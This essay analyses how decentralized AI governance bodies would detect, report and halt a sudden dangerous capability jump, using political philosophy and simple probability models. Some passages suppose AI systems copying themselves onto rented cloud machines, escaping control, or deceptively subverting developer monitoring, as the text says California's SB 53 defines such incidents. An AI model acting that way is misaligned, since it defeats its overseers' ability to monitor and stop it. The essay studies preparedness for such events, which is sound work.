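# How Decentralized AI Governance Would Respond to a Sudden Capability Jump

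## The bodies that would have to respond

No single body governs advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The companies that build the most capable models write their own safety policies. National governments, the European Union and the United Nations each oversee some part of the work, and governments also deal with one another at summits and bilaterally. This arrangement, in which many bodies have overlapping tasks and no common superior, is called decentralized governance, or polycentric governance among scholars. Critics often object that if an AI system abruptly became dangerous, officials would still be arguing over whose job it was to respond while the harm was under way. This objection is hard to judge in the abstract because it depends on what particular offices can do in a given week.

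So suppose that on a Monday, testers at an AI company give an unreleased model a one-line instruction and it breaks into a replica of a power grid's control system, unaided. The company's previous model never got past the login page. The testers tell the head of safety, who tells the chief executive, and by that evening one of them has to decide whether the company's engineers, who have had the model writing code for three weeks, should keep using it. On Tuesday the government has to hear of it. That means a technical office able to repeat the test, and also somebody with the authority to act on the result, who probably sits in another building. Grid operators need a warning, abroad as well as at home. Rival companies may be a month from the same result, so they have to learn enough to look for the ability in their own models, but not so much that they learn how to produce it. If the company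 rents its machines, the cloud provider comes in too. By Friday someone must have decided what to stop, and stopped it. (Friday is arbitrary. It stands for any deadline too short for people to negotiate an arrangement that they do not already have.)

### What counts as a sudden capability jump

A sudden capability jump occurs when an AI system abruptly gains a dangerous ability, faster than the bodies overseeing it had planned for. Because the definition depends on those plans, the same model can be a jump for one government and an expected result for another. Plans also have gaps. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) note in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that the UK's National Security Risk Assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and those rated less likely than once in 100,000 years. An ability left out for either reason could count as sudden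 in Britain even if many researchers had expected it.

In an accident, unlike a capability jump, a system whose abilities its makers understood does harm because somebody configured it badly or a safeguard failed. The people responsible have to contain the damage and repair the fault, but they don't have to revise their idea of what AI can do unless the accident is how they discover a jump. Misuse of known abilities is also different from a jump, because defenders know roughly what they face, even when the problem is serious. For example, the International AI Safety Report (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes underground marketplaces that sell ready-made AI tools to attackers with little skill. Steady progress can be very fast and still not be a jump. According to the same report, leading systems became able in 2025 to finish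 some software tasks that take a human programmer several hours, which anyone following the trend could have planned for.

Real cases are likely to be less clear than the break-in on Monday. In 2025 several developers released models with heavier safeguards because they could not rule out through testing that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons, though nobody had shown that they could. If an emergency began with this kind of uncertainty, people would first argue about whether it was an emergency.

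### What a halt can stop

A trained model is a very large set of numbers, called its model weights. Anyone with a copy can run the model if they have the computing power, meaning the specialized chips that companies use to train and run models. The weights are a file that people can copy, while the chips are physical objects that sit in buildings and draw a lot of electricity. This is roughly why *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) treats computing power as the main point of intervention, with mandatory reporting, audits and espionage as other ways to find out what developers are doing.

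A halt is an enforced or agreed stop to training, internal use or release. A halt to training keeps a developer from producing new or improved weights. A halt to internal use switches a model off inside the company that made it, and a halt to release keeps the model from customers and the public.

In the Monday case, a halt to training comes too late to prevent the new ability from emerging, though it would still matter for the next model and for rivals. A halt to release is the easiest for outsiders to observe, and it has at least one apparent precedent. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* (2026), a Canadian trade-press article from June, mentions in passing that the US had halted the release of an Anthropic model the week before. But an unreleased model can keep running on the company's own machines, writing code and perhaps helping to build its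 successor. Only a halt to internal use would stop that, and outsiders would struggle to confirm it. None of the three halts would recall a copy that someone has already stolen or published.

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* divides the matter slightly differently, into limits on training, post-training (further adjustment of an already trained model) and inference (running a model for any purpose). It argues that once dangerous systems exist, governance has to act on inference. Some developers have accepted the principle, at least on paper. Nine governments and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) on 9 November. In the text published by the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs, developers commit to mechanisms for shutting down models "within their control, including during training and internal use". The signatories include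 OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not Google, Meta or the governments of the United States and China.

### The existing bodies

| Body | Task | Legal power | Emergency role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Build, test and run models | Control over their own weights and machines, none over rivals | Usually first to know; each follows a safety policy of its own making |
| Safety institutes | Test advanced models, do research, write guidance | Little of their own; access rests largely on agreements with developers | May learn of a danger early through testing before release |
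| The Network (ten government members) | Improves and compares test methods | None | None |
| EU AI Office | Applies the EU's AI Act to makers of general-purpose models | Statutory, within the EU market | Receives reports of serious incidents |
| Summit series | Produces declarations and voluntary pledges | None | None; meets on a diplomatic calendar |
| UN bodies | Scientific advice and political debate | The Security Council can bind states, subject to five vetoes | The Council can meet urgently, as for any threat to peace |
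| Bilateral channels | Contact between two governments or two institutes | None | The US and China agreed on an incident channel in September 2026 |

Developers come first in the table because the rest of the response depends on what they notice and pass on. Several have made if-then commitments, which are promises to take a stated measure once a stated capability appears. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, gives as examples Anthropic's safety levels, OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" gates and Google DeepMind's critical capability levels. Mengesha objects that each company wrote its triggers for its own use, so its staff can see when to tighten security but nobody can learn from them what other companies would do. In the later paper, Mengesha and colleagues add that thresholds differ substantially between developers and that outsiders have no reliable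 way to check whether a model has crossed one.

Safety institutes are governments' own testers of AI models. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes three functions: research, testing with companies before release, and guidance. The American institute has changed its name twice and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* (2026), from the Slovenian daily Delo, cites Stanford's AI Index as counting 59 notable models released by American developers in 2025 and one by British developers. It gives the annual budgets as $15 million for CAISSI and nearly $90 million for the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The British institute is therefore better funded, but British developers release almost none of the notable models, and the institute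 has no authority over data centers in the United States.

Responsibility can be unclear even within one national government. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites an October report that the Trump administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. A White House official said the move followed coordination problems with the Commerce Department, where CAISSI sits. In China, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) explains, the Emergency Response Law divides any emergency into four phases: prevention and preparedness, early warning, rescue, and reconstruction. President Xi Jinping called in April 2025 for early warning and emergency response systems for AI. Yet Delo describes oversight spread across the cyberspace administration, the industry and science ministries, and the national planning commission,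 while many of the leading technical experts work in private institutes that cannot demand access to a company's models.

The EU AI Office is the only body in the table with statutory power over developers in more than one country. According to CSIS, the AI Act gave it the job of drawing up codes of practice under which developers identify, assess, manage and report "systemic" risks.

### The Network and its mandate

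The institutes' joint body is the obvious candidate for an international emergency role, and the name it used for its first year suggested such a role. On 21 May 2024, at the AI summit in Seoul, ten countries and the EU signed the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). It led to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which first met in San Francisco that November with the United States as chair. By then Kenya had joined, while Germany and Italy, which had signed in Seoul, took part only through the EU. That left ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The announcements of 2026 list the same ten, and China has never been a member.

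The US standards agency NIST set out the founding program in a fact sheet, *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International...* (2024). Members agreed to collaborate on safety research, best practices for testing, common approaches to matters such as interpreting test results, and inclusion and information sharing. Governments and foundations committed more than $11 million, all of it for research on synthetic content such as deepfakes. In a first joint test, experts from the US, UK and Singapore institutes examined Meta's Llama 3.1 405B for general academic knowledge, made-up answers and performance in several languages. The test was a pilot of testing methods, and nobody presented it as a search for dangerous abilities.

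Information sharing is the item on that list closest to emergency work. In *Key Questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) identified problems with it before the Network's first meeting. A company may be less willing to let one institute test its model if nine others will see the results, and results about cyberattacks touch on national security. They proposed a secretariat and secure channels like those financial intelligence units use to share data. They also noted that the Network had no formal procedure for making decisions, and called it "a gathering of various different entities rather than itself an entity".

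The network's later work dealt more directly with dangerous abilities, while its stated purpose narrowed. In July 2025 members published a joint test of AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks with tools. The Australian government's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) lists leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity among the problems the test covered. In December 2025 members met in San Diego and took the name International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025) presents the change as a renewed focus on measurement science and announces that the UK would become coordinator. The US center takes part for its own aims, which NIST described in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and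 Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) as promoting innovation, reflecting American values and working to "counter authoritarian influence". A body with that purpose would be poorly suited to emergency communication with Beijing, even if it had a hotline.

In July 2026 the members met again in Seoul, alongside a machine-learning conference. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the meeting coincided with the completion of the Network's first guidance document, and that the Network would next give particular attention to agents. The guidance, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), covers automatically graded tests that already exist. It excludes tests of agents, adversarial probing of safeguards, studies of how much a model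 helps a human do harm, and the interpretation of results.

It would be unfair to make too much of this, since the members wrote the document for outside evaluators who are just starting, and individual institutes run harder tests. Still, an off-the-shelf test is likely to miss an ability that no earlier model had. The guidance gives one warning relevant to capability jumps, which is that testers may underestimate a model if they fail at "capability elicitation", the work of drawing out what it can do. Someone can therefore discover a dangerous ability months after training ended, when customers already have the model.

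Nothing in the Network's own documents suggests that it has an emergency mandate. Its *Mission statement* (2024) describes the members as technical organizations. None of the founding priorities, the change of December 2025 or the plans announced in Seoul gives any member a duty to warn the others, a deadline for doing so or the power to stop a model. The Paris signatories did not change this. They recognized the Network's role in making evaluation methods and results comparable, and dealt with rapid alerts in a separate passage that does not name the Network.

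The Network might still help informally. AI Safety Asia (2026), which co-hosted a session on AI crises at the India summit in February, argued afterwards in a press release that joint testing builds the trust that lets regulators call one another. That seems plausible, but it is an organizer's claim, and no one has yet tried this in an emergency. AI Safety Asia also said in the release that operational channels are missing between the people responsible for technical evaluation, and the Network brings those people together.

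### The four steps of a response

The response in the imagined week has four steps. First, someone has to detect the ability and be confident enough in the finding to pass it on. Second, someone has to report it to an office that can act. According to Delo, no US federal law yet requires developers to do this. Third, governments and companies have to confer to compare evidence and settle who does what. Finally, someone has to halt training, internal use or release, and make sure the halt holds.

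Mengesha and colleagues arrive at nearly the same list using a different scenario, in which an unreleased model copies itself onto rented cloud machines. They ask who would detect this, which agency would be responsible for responding, whom that agency should consult and what legal powers it would need to stop the model.

These steps may not happen in the order listed. A cautious developer would halt internal use on Monday night, before reporting anything, and if a foreign institute raised doubts on Wednesday, everyone might have to return to testing. It is less clear how much one missing step would damage the rest of the response. In a pilot exercise, Mengesha and colleagues rated government capabilities against a set of crisis scenarios. They found that some cases of lost control over an AI system required up to 12 of the 13 capabilities, with no substitute for any of them, so a single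 gap would defeat the response. Biological scenarios depended on far fewer. The team rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice and by its own members, and it treats the results as tentative. If the pattern holds in a larger exercise, a government that can test models well but has no legal means to stop one would be little better placed on Friday than a government that can do neither.

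## The argument that emergencies need a central authority

It is natural to react to that week by wanting somebody in charge. If one office did the testing, received the reports and could order the halt, an official there could act on Monday night and would not still be persuading others on Friday. The Leviathan argument generalizes this reaction, claiming that safety from a grave danger requires one authority able to compel everyone. It is named after Leviathan, the 1651 book in which the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes defended undivided government. Applied to a sudden capability jump, the argument has four premises and a conclusion.

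1. A dangerous jump leaves little time to respond.
2. A response works only if every developer capable of producing the ability stops.
3. Independent bodies cannot bring this about in time.
4. A single authority could.

Therefore governments should concentrate control over advanced AI in one authority beforehand.

Premise 1 explains why negotiation would fail and why the authority would have to be set up before the emergency. The conclusion still doesn't quite follow, because someone could accept all four premises and reject it on the ground that such an authority would abuse its power or make worse mistakes than the bodies it replaced.

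"A single authority" is also ambiguous, since it can mean a national government or a world body. Premises 3 and 4 sound most plausible for a national government. A legislature can give one agency the power to close a data center, and police can carry out the order. But premise 2 concerns every capable developer in the world, and developers in the United States and China answer to different governments. A reader can easily accept premise 4 with the US government in mind and then draw a conclusion about the whole world, which has no such authority.

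### Hobbes on power held in advance

Hobbes made the case for premise 3 in chapter 17 of *Leviathan*. People who each follow their own judgment disagree about how best to use their strength, so they hinder one another even when they face the same enemy. Promises don't solve this, he wrote, because "covenants, without the sword, are but words". He had also argued in chapter 13 that mutual fear is enough to give each side a reason to strike first, even if neither is bad. A developer that would like to stop training but doubts that its rivals have stopped is in roughly this position.

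A less drastic arrangement would be a single command that lasts only as long as the danger. Hobbes rejected this because he thought allies who win a war under one commander fall out as soon as they no longer share an enemy. In chapter 19 of Leviathan, he added that ruling assemblies do appoint temporary dictators in great dangers, and that these dictators have permanently taken power from assemblies more often than regents have from infant kings. He was arguing against rule by assembly, but his observation is at least as good a warning about emergency powers.

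In chapter 29 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes explains why the authority must have its powers beforehand. A king sometimes accepts less power than defense requires, hoping to take the rest back when he needs it. Taking it back then looks like an injustice, and many of his subjects are ready to rebel. A government that first claimed the power to halt a company's internal use of its model during a crisis would have a similar problem, because it would spend the crisis in court. This seems right to me, but it only shows that the power should be in law early, and a legislature can do that without giving the same office every other power.

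Hobbes argued that a government's powers cannot be separated, because the right to judge is useless without soldiers, and soldiers are useless without the right to raise money. Many states with divided powers have survived, which counts against this as a general theory. But his argument does apply to a safety institute that can test a model and has no means of stopping it.

Hobbes did not extend this argument to a world government. He wrote in chapter 13 that kings stand toward one another in the "posture of gladiators", with forts, guns and spies along their frontiers, and he counted that as a state of war. But he thought kings protect their subjects' work by standing guard, so this state of war does not bring the misery that individuals suffer without a government.

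Hobbes's premises can still support an argument for a world authority. He argued that individuals need a common power partly because even the weakest person can kill the strongest. If a small group abroad could use an AI system to wreck a power grid, states would be similarly vulnerable, and his reason for not extending the argument to them would lose much of its force. But a world authority would almost certainly be an assembly of governments, and Hobbes thought assemblies were bad at acting quickly. He complained that they cannot take advice in secret and that the absence of a few members can undo today what the rest decided yesterday.

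### Locke and Schmitt on emergencies the law did not foresee

John Locke accepted part of premise 3 without wanting an undivided sovereign. In chapter 14 of the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), he observed that lawmaking bodies are usually too large to act as quickly as needed. Lawmakers also cannot foresee everything. For example, someone may have to pull down an innocent man's house to stop a fire from spreading, even if property law forbids it. Locke therefore left the executive a power he called prerogative, the discretion to act for the public good without legal instruction and sometimes against the law.

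The discretion Locke calls prerogative belongs to one branch of a government whose powers remain divided, and it lasts only while the ruler uses it for the public good. Locke warned that good princes endanger liberty because their successors treat the precedents as a right. If the ruler and the people disagree about whether a use was proper, he held, no judge on earth can settle the dispute. His account supports an office that can act quickly within a national government, but it offers very little support for a world body, because prerogative rests on a people's permission and no world public has given it.

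The German jurist Carl Schmitt wrote in *Political Theology* (1922), "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception." By the exception he meant a danger so extreme that the state suspends its ordinary law. He argued that nobody can list in advance the details of such an emergency or the measures that would end it, so the most a constitution can do is name the person who will act.

If Schmitt was right that the law cannot predict emergencies in detail, then if-then commitments have a serious weakness, because a company can only attach a measure to a capability that somebody thought of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Schmitt* makes the obvious reply that a law can set conditions for declaring an emergency and limits on the means without predicting what the emergency will be. It adds that many Western democracies plainly have a legal order even though nobody in them seems able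 to suspend the whole law. The entry also says that Schmitt sided with the Nazis after 1933 and defended Hitler's killings of political opponents. Scholars still dispute how far that discredits his earlier theory.

Schmitt defined sovereignty as a monopoly on deciding, not a monopoly on coercion, and that distinction is useful regardless. In the Monday case, somebody has to decide whether the break-in is an emergency, and somebody has to be able to switch off the machines. A national government can do both. A treaty might give a world body the power to decide, and its ruling could end a good deal of argument, but a developer whose own government ignored the ruling would keep training.

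### Bostrom's version and the AI versions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom extended the argument from the state to the world. He asked what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Physicists could not have kept the secret for long, and a few people in any large population would have used such a bomb. Bostrom hypothesizes that if technological development continues, the devastation of civilization will at some point become extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing what is forbidden, no mechanism reliably solves coordination problems between states, and people's motives vary widely. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or the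 loss of more than half of world output for over a decade.

Bostrom argues that states would need extremely effective preventive policing to stop individuals from using a dangerous technology. The world would need strong global governance to deal with states that have strong incentives to use the technology or to refuse to police it. Some dangers would require both. He adds that, for this narrow purpose, a superpower dominant enough to impose a solution on everyone else could theoretically replace a world body. This is a third meaning of "single authority", a national government with global reach, and most other governments would presumably see it as a threat.

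His treatment of timing is the best modern defense of acting beforehand. Governments need time to explain why an arrangement is necessary, answer objections, negotiate terms and set up the machinery, and a single holdout can delay them for decades. Both superpowers lived in fear of nuclear war throughout the Cold War and achieved only limited disarmament. Meanwhile the warning before a disaster could be as short as "hours or days". (Bostrom wrote this about surveillance to stop individuals from misusing something like a published biology result. It is not an estimate for AI.)

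His example also differs from advanced AI because millions of people own glass and batteries, while few companies can train a leading model. Bostrom notes that a new technology may at first require special skills and equipment, and that screening the few people who have them could then gain several years. A dangerous AI model is closer to this case than to the homemade bomb until someone steals or publishes its weights. Bostrom also treats the hypothesis as an open question, warns that a world government would be a single point of failure, and offers no overall verdict on whether to build one.

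In *AI and Leviathan* (2023), a three-part essay for the Foundation for American Innovation, Samuel Hammond predicts that widely available AI will be at least as destabilizing as the printing press, which led to civil wars and eventually to the consolidated nation-state. He complains in the second part that people who worry about AI safety focus on AI's direct effects and overlook its effects on institutions. In an interview with the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit, he said he expected a transition like earlier ones but much faster. Despite the essay's title, he does not propose an emergency halt, and he states in the first part that he is not arguing for a pause in development. He says the goal should be to master AI, with new oversight of the most powerful models and faster work on defensive AI.

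In his later work, he is more worried about the remedy. *AGI, governments, and free societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) argues that artificial general intelligence could push a society toward a "despotic Leviathan", through surveillance and control, or toward an "absent Leviathan", as the state loses legitimacy to private actors who have the technology. Both are failures of national government.

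People who accept Bostrom's point about timing can still disagree about what has to exist in advance. LawAI, a research group on law and AI, is deeply uncertain about what future systems will be able to do, so it recommends avoiding overregulation for now while quickly building the institutions, information channels and legal authorities that a competent response would need. On this view, a government prepares its powers early and can divide them among several bodies.

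### The Ostroms' reply

The political scientists Vincent and Elinor Ostrom opposed merging overlapping public bodies for much of their careers. In 1961 Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren argued that different public services work best at different scales, and that formally independent bodies can work as a system if they contract with one another, compete, and have some way to resolve conflicts. They called this arrangement polycentric. They were writing about American metropolitan areas, where reformers considered the dozens of cities and special districts wasteful duplication. Elinor Ostrom later compared police forces and found that in similar neighborhoods, small departments often performed as well as large ones or better, though larger units had advantages in specialized work such as crime laboratories.

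Elinor Ostrom's most direct answer to the Leviathan argument, in *Governing the Commons* (1990), concerns local knowledge. Two herders share a pasture. If both restrain themselves, each earns 10. A herder who overgrazes while the other holds back earns 11, so both are tempted. Suppose a central authority fines overgrazers 2. If it always knows who overgrazed, overgrazing earns only 9 and the temptation disappears. But if it judges correctly only 70 percent of the time, and otherwise fines the innocent and spares the guilty, restraint earns 10 − 0.3 × 2 = 9.4 on average and overgrazing earns 11 − 0.7 × 2 = 9.6, so the herders still overgraze. With these payoffs, the authority has to be right more than 75 percent of the time for its fines to deter overgrazing.

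Raising the fine to 3 would be enough here, as a defender of central authority could point out. But heavier fines also fall on the innocent, and an authority that guesses at random achieves nothing, however large the fine. To enforce a halt to training, an authority would need to know which data centers are training what. The developers' staff, their cloud providers and the officials who deal with them regularly are the most likely to know. An authority could collect this information beforehand, but the power to punish would not provide it.

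The Ostroms' next point is redundancy. Suppose one excellent safety institute would notice a dangerous ability with probability 0.90, while three mediocre ones would each notice it with probability 0.60. If the three work independently, the probability that at least one notices is 1 − 0.4³, or about 0.94, which is higher than the excellent institute's. But institutes that use the same tests will miss the same things, which is a drawback of the common methods that the Network promotes. Having more institutes also makes a false alarm more likely. If each of the three independently raises one with probability 0.05, the probability that at least one does is about 0.14.

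Several bodies can also correct one another's errors. If one institute wrongly reports a dangerous ability, another can repeat the test and find the mistake within days, provided that it doesn't answer to the same superior. The Ostroms also had slower learning in mind, in which communities try different rules and keep those that work. Premise 1 weakens this part of their argument, because farmers who share an irrigation canal can change a bad rule next season, while a government facing a severe capability jump may get no second try. Elinor Ostrom's successful communities also had monitors and penalties for people who broke the rules, so her work gives little support for relying on promises alone.

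### Which emergency tasks depend on everyone

Redundancy helps when only one of several independent bodies needs to succeed, but it does harm when a single failure is enough to cause the bad outcome, because each additional body is another that can fail. Premise 2 assumes that an AI emergency is entirely the second kind of problem.

Global public goods are benefits that no country can keep from the others. In *Why Cooperate?*, the economist Scott Barrett (2007) sorts them by whose effort decides the outcome. Deflecting an asteroid is a best-effort task because one capable country, or a small group, can do it for everyone. Polio eradication is a weakest-link task because the disease can spread again from a single country that fails to eliminate it. Climate change mitigation depends on the total effort of all countries, so every country's cuts count, but the refusal of a small country does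 not ruin the result.

The same sorting works for the tasks in an AI emergency.

| Task | Type | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the ability and giving a warning | Best-effort | One competent tester with a channel to others is enough |
| Writing a patch for the software under attack | Best-effort | Everyone can use one good patch |
| Installing the patch | Mostly summed-effort | Each operator that installs it reduces the damage |
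| Halting release | Summed-effort; weakest-link if anyone publishes the weights | Harm usually grows with the number of users, but published weights cannot be recalled |
| Halting internal use | Summed-effort or weakest-link | Depends on whether one running model could do irreversible harm |
| Halting training | Weakest-link | One developer that continues can produce the ability again |

So premise 2 is false for warnings and patches. For these tasks, a central authority would help mostly by providing money, since states tend to leave best-effort tasks to others who can pay for them. Premise 2 is most plausible for a halt to training, and for a halt to internal use when a single system could cause a catastrophe.

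Timing further limits the argument. On Monday only one company has the model, and halting internal use there takes one decision. Other developers matter once they are close to the same result. If the jump came from something specific to one laboratory, governments have some time before premise 2 applies. If several developers are about to reach the ability together, the jump was probably visible in the trend, which weakens premise 1. Both premises hold fully only if the jump came from a simple method that others can copy within days. This is possible, and a careless warning could bring it about.

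The label "weakest-link" may be too optimistic even for a halt to training. Barrett gives a separate chapter to mutual restraint, in which states agree on what they ought not to do. A country that has nearly eliminated polio usually wants to finish, but a developer may want to continue training because it expects its rivals to stop. Let the gain from continuing be *g*, and suppose that continuing raises by *d* the probability of a disaster in which the developer would lose *L*. A developer that considers only its own interest continues if *g* > *dL*.

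If nobody can control a model, *L* might include the developer's own destruction. Each developer then wants to stop as long as the others do, and reliable information about the others could be enough. If the model is instead good at attacking foreign power grids, most of the harm falls on other people, so *L* is small and continuing is attractive. That is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party gains by defecting though all would be better off if none did. Barrett (1999) writes that decentralization is fatal to the collective good when the parties play such a game only once. His *Coordination vs. Voluntarism and Enforcement in Sustaining International Environmental Cooperation* (2016) finds that states struggle to enforce cooperation but coordinate relatively easily. The need for a central authority therefore depends a good deal on how much harm developers and their governments expect to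 suffer themselves.

### What enforcement changes

Take the case most favorable to premise 2, in which every developer has to stop. Suppose there are seven, and each complies with probability 0.95, independently of the others. The probability that all seven comply is 0.95⁷, or about 0.70. If each complies with probability 0.99, it is 0.93. (These figures are illustrative. Nobody has measured how likely any developer is to obey a halt.)

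| Probability that each complies | 3 developers | 7 developers | 15 developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.48 | 0.21 |
| 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.46 |
| 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.86 |

The Leviathan argument is most persuasive here. Even if each of seven developers is very likely to cooperate, there is still a 30 percent chance that at least one won't, and that chance rises as more companies learn to build such models.

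However, independence is a strong assumption, because developers watch one another and the same rumor or court ruling could sway them all. The probability that all seven comply would be 0.95 if refusals always came together, and 0.65 if no two developers ever refused at once. The calculation also treats one holdout as a complete failure. If each developer that continues instead has a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster, the overall chance of disaster is about 3 percent rather than 30.

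Enforcement can make widespread compliance more likely in several ways. If a defector suffers a penalty *F* with probability *c*, a developer continues only when *g* > *dL* + *cF*, so more developers comply. A licensing law could reduce the number of developers capable of the work. A single public order also lets each company know that its competitors have received the same instruction, which makes compliance less risky.

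A central authority does not make developers outside its reach more likely to comply. Suppose that seven developers each comply independently with probability 0.95, so that all seven comply with probability 0.70. If five of them are in one country and a national law makes their compliance certain, the probability that all seven comply rises to 0.90. But if the other two developers' government suspects a trick and the probability for each falls to 0.5, the probability that all seven comply is only 0.25. Without the law it would have been 0.19. A world body could cover all seven, but only if it could compel the governments that host them. Otherwise, the probability of full compliance also depends on whether each government obeys.

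Enforcement also does not help anyone notice the danger. If a central authority's only testing office detects the jump with probability 0.70, and each developer then obeys its orders with probability 0.99, the authority succeeds with probability 0.65. Three independent institutes like those above succeed with the same probability if each developer complies voluntarily with probability 0.95. Combining the three institutes with the enforceable order raises the probability to 0.87. With these numbers, the gain comes from giving one authority the power to halt training while several institutes test for danger. Premises 1 to 4 give no reason to centralize the testing as well.

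## Detecting a dangerous jump and reporting it

Three institutes are more likely than one to notice a danger, but only if all three can examine the model. On the Monday of the imagined week, none of them can, because the model is on the developer's machines. The developer's own testers ran the test, so whether anyone in government learns the result by Friday depends on what the developer has promised to share and what the law requires it to disclose.

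### Who sees a new ability first

The developer is usually the first to see a dangerous jump, and for a while nobody else can. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, call this "detection asymmetry". They argue that for most types of AI incident, developers hold nearly all the early evidence and have the least institutional incentive to report it. A company that reports a dangerous ability may have to delay a release while its rivals carry on. But developers don't see all the evidence. If a model helps a user design a weapon, the company has the conversation but doesn't know what the user built, and the police who find the weapon may never see the conversation.

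Some warnings do come from outside the companies. Intelligence analysts, journalists and independent auditors uncovered a cluster of Russian influence campaigns that used generative AI, and Gomez and colleagues point out that even perfect data sharing among developers would not have revealed it. But these investigators could study material that was already circulating in public, and on Monday they would have had none to study.

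Chinese law involves regulators earlier for some models. As *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* explains, rules from 2023 require providers of public-facing models that could influence public opinion to register them and pass a security assessment before release. The assessors check for such things as socialist values, discrimination and reliability, so a model could pass without anyone checking whether it can attack a power grid. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and offensive hacking, but it has not published the results. In 2025, a government-affiliated institute examined fifteen code-writing models from Chinese developers and rated two as high risk. One of its concerns was how often non-professionals could get complete attack code.

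In the United States, the government's testers depend on agreements with developers. Slides from NIST (2026) describe memoranda that give the American institute, CAISSI, "privileged access to models pre and post deployment" and let it share results confidentially so that developers can improve their safeguards. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Frontier AI National Security Testing Agreements* (2026), the institute signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026, under its previous name. CDO Magazine reported that these agreements also support testing in classified settings and collaboration with other agencies through a national security taskforce. If the institute found a dangerous ability, it would therefore have a way to tell security officials.

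Access before deployment may come too late. It is useful on Monday only if it begins while the company is still using the model internally, and that stage can last a long time before release. The engineers in the example have already used theirs for three weeks. If the institute receives a model shortly before launch, it might repeat the break-in test two months after the company's staff first ran it.

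Money is also short. If CAISSI's annual budget were divided evenly among the notable models that American developers released in 2025, each would get about $254,000, including salaries and computing. The UK institute's larger budget would provide about $1.5 million per model. Most of those models probably didn't need close study, but somebody has to work out which ones do. Lizzi Lee and Simon Hedlin note in their commentary for Delo that it is still undecided whether any US government body should have enough computing power to run its own tests.

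### What tests can miss

The result on Monday was easy to interpret because the model broke in after a single instruction. If a model instead succeeds at an attack in 2 percent of independent attempts, testers who try ten times have about an 82 percent chance (0.98¹⁰) of seeing no success, and may well record that the model lacks the ability. An attacker who tries a hundred times has an 87 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Testers also need to find the right instructions and tools, which is the elicitation problem that the Network warns about in its guidance.

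Steady improvement can look sudden, too. Suppose breaking into the grid takes ten steps, and the model has the same chance of completing each one, independently of the others.

| Probability of completing each step | Probability of completing all ten |
|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.03 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 |

Testers who count only complete break-ins would see almost nothing from the weakest of these models and a serious danger two or three models later. Scoring each step would have shown them the improvement earlier. So whether the break-in counts as a sudden capability jump depends partly on how people scored the earlier models.

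Not every jump can be explained away like this. Suppose the login page was the previous model's only weakness in the Monday case, and a new training method happened to fix it. Scoring each step would have shown that the previous model could do nine steps and not the other one, but nobody would have known when a model would learn to do the remaining step.

An index that combines many tests can hide a jump in a single ability. If an index averages 20 tests and a model's score on one of them rises from 5 to 85 percent while the others stay the same, the index rises by only four points, which could pass for ordinary progress. Smooth growth in such an index is therefore weak evidence that no dangerous ability has appeared abruptly. Also, once a model completes nearly every task in a test collection, scores can't show whether its successor is slightly better or far better. Testers encounter this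 problem first with the strongest models.

More frequent testing helps with some of this. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, developers commit to lighter evaluations at trigger points during a model's life, which they can define by training compute, stage of development or the number of users with access. A test halfway through training might catch the ability before engineers start using the model, if it tests for that ability.

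### What developers have to report

Once the testers believe their result, the next step is to tell the government. But the relevant laws mostly cover incidents, which usually don't include test results.

California's law is a good place to start because its definitions are precise. Under the State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), known as SB 53, developers of the largest models must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

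- unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk

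The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

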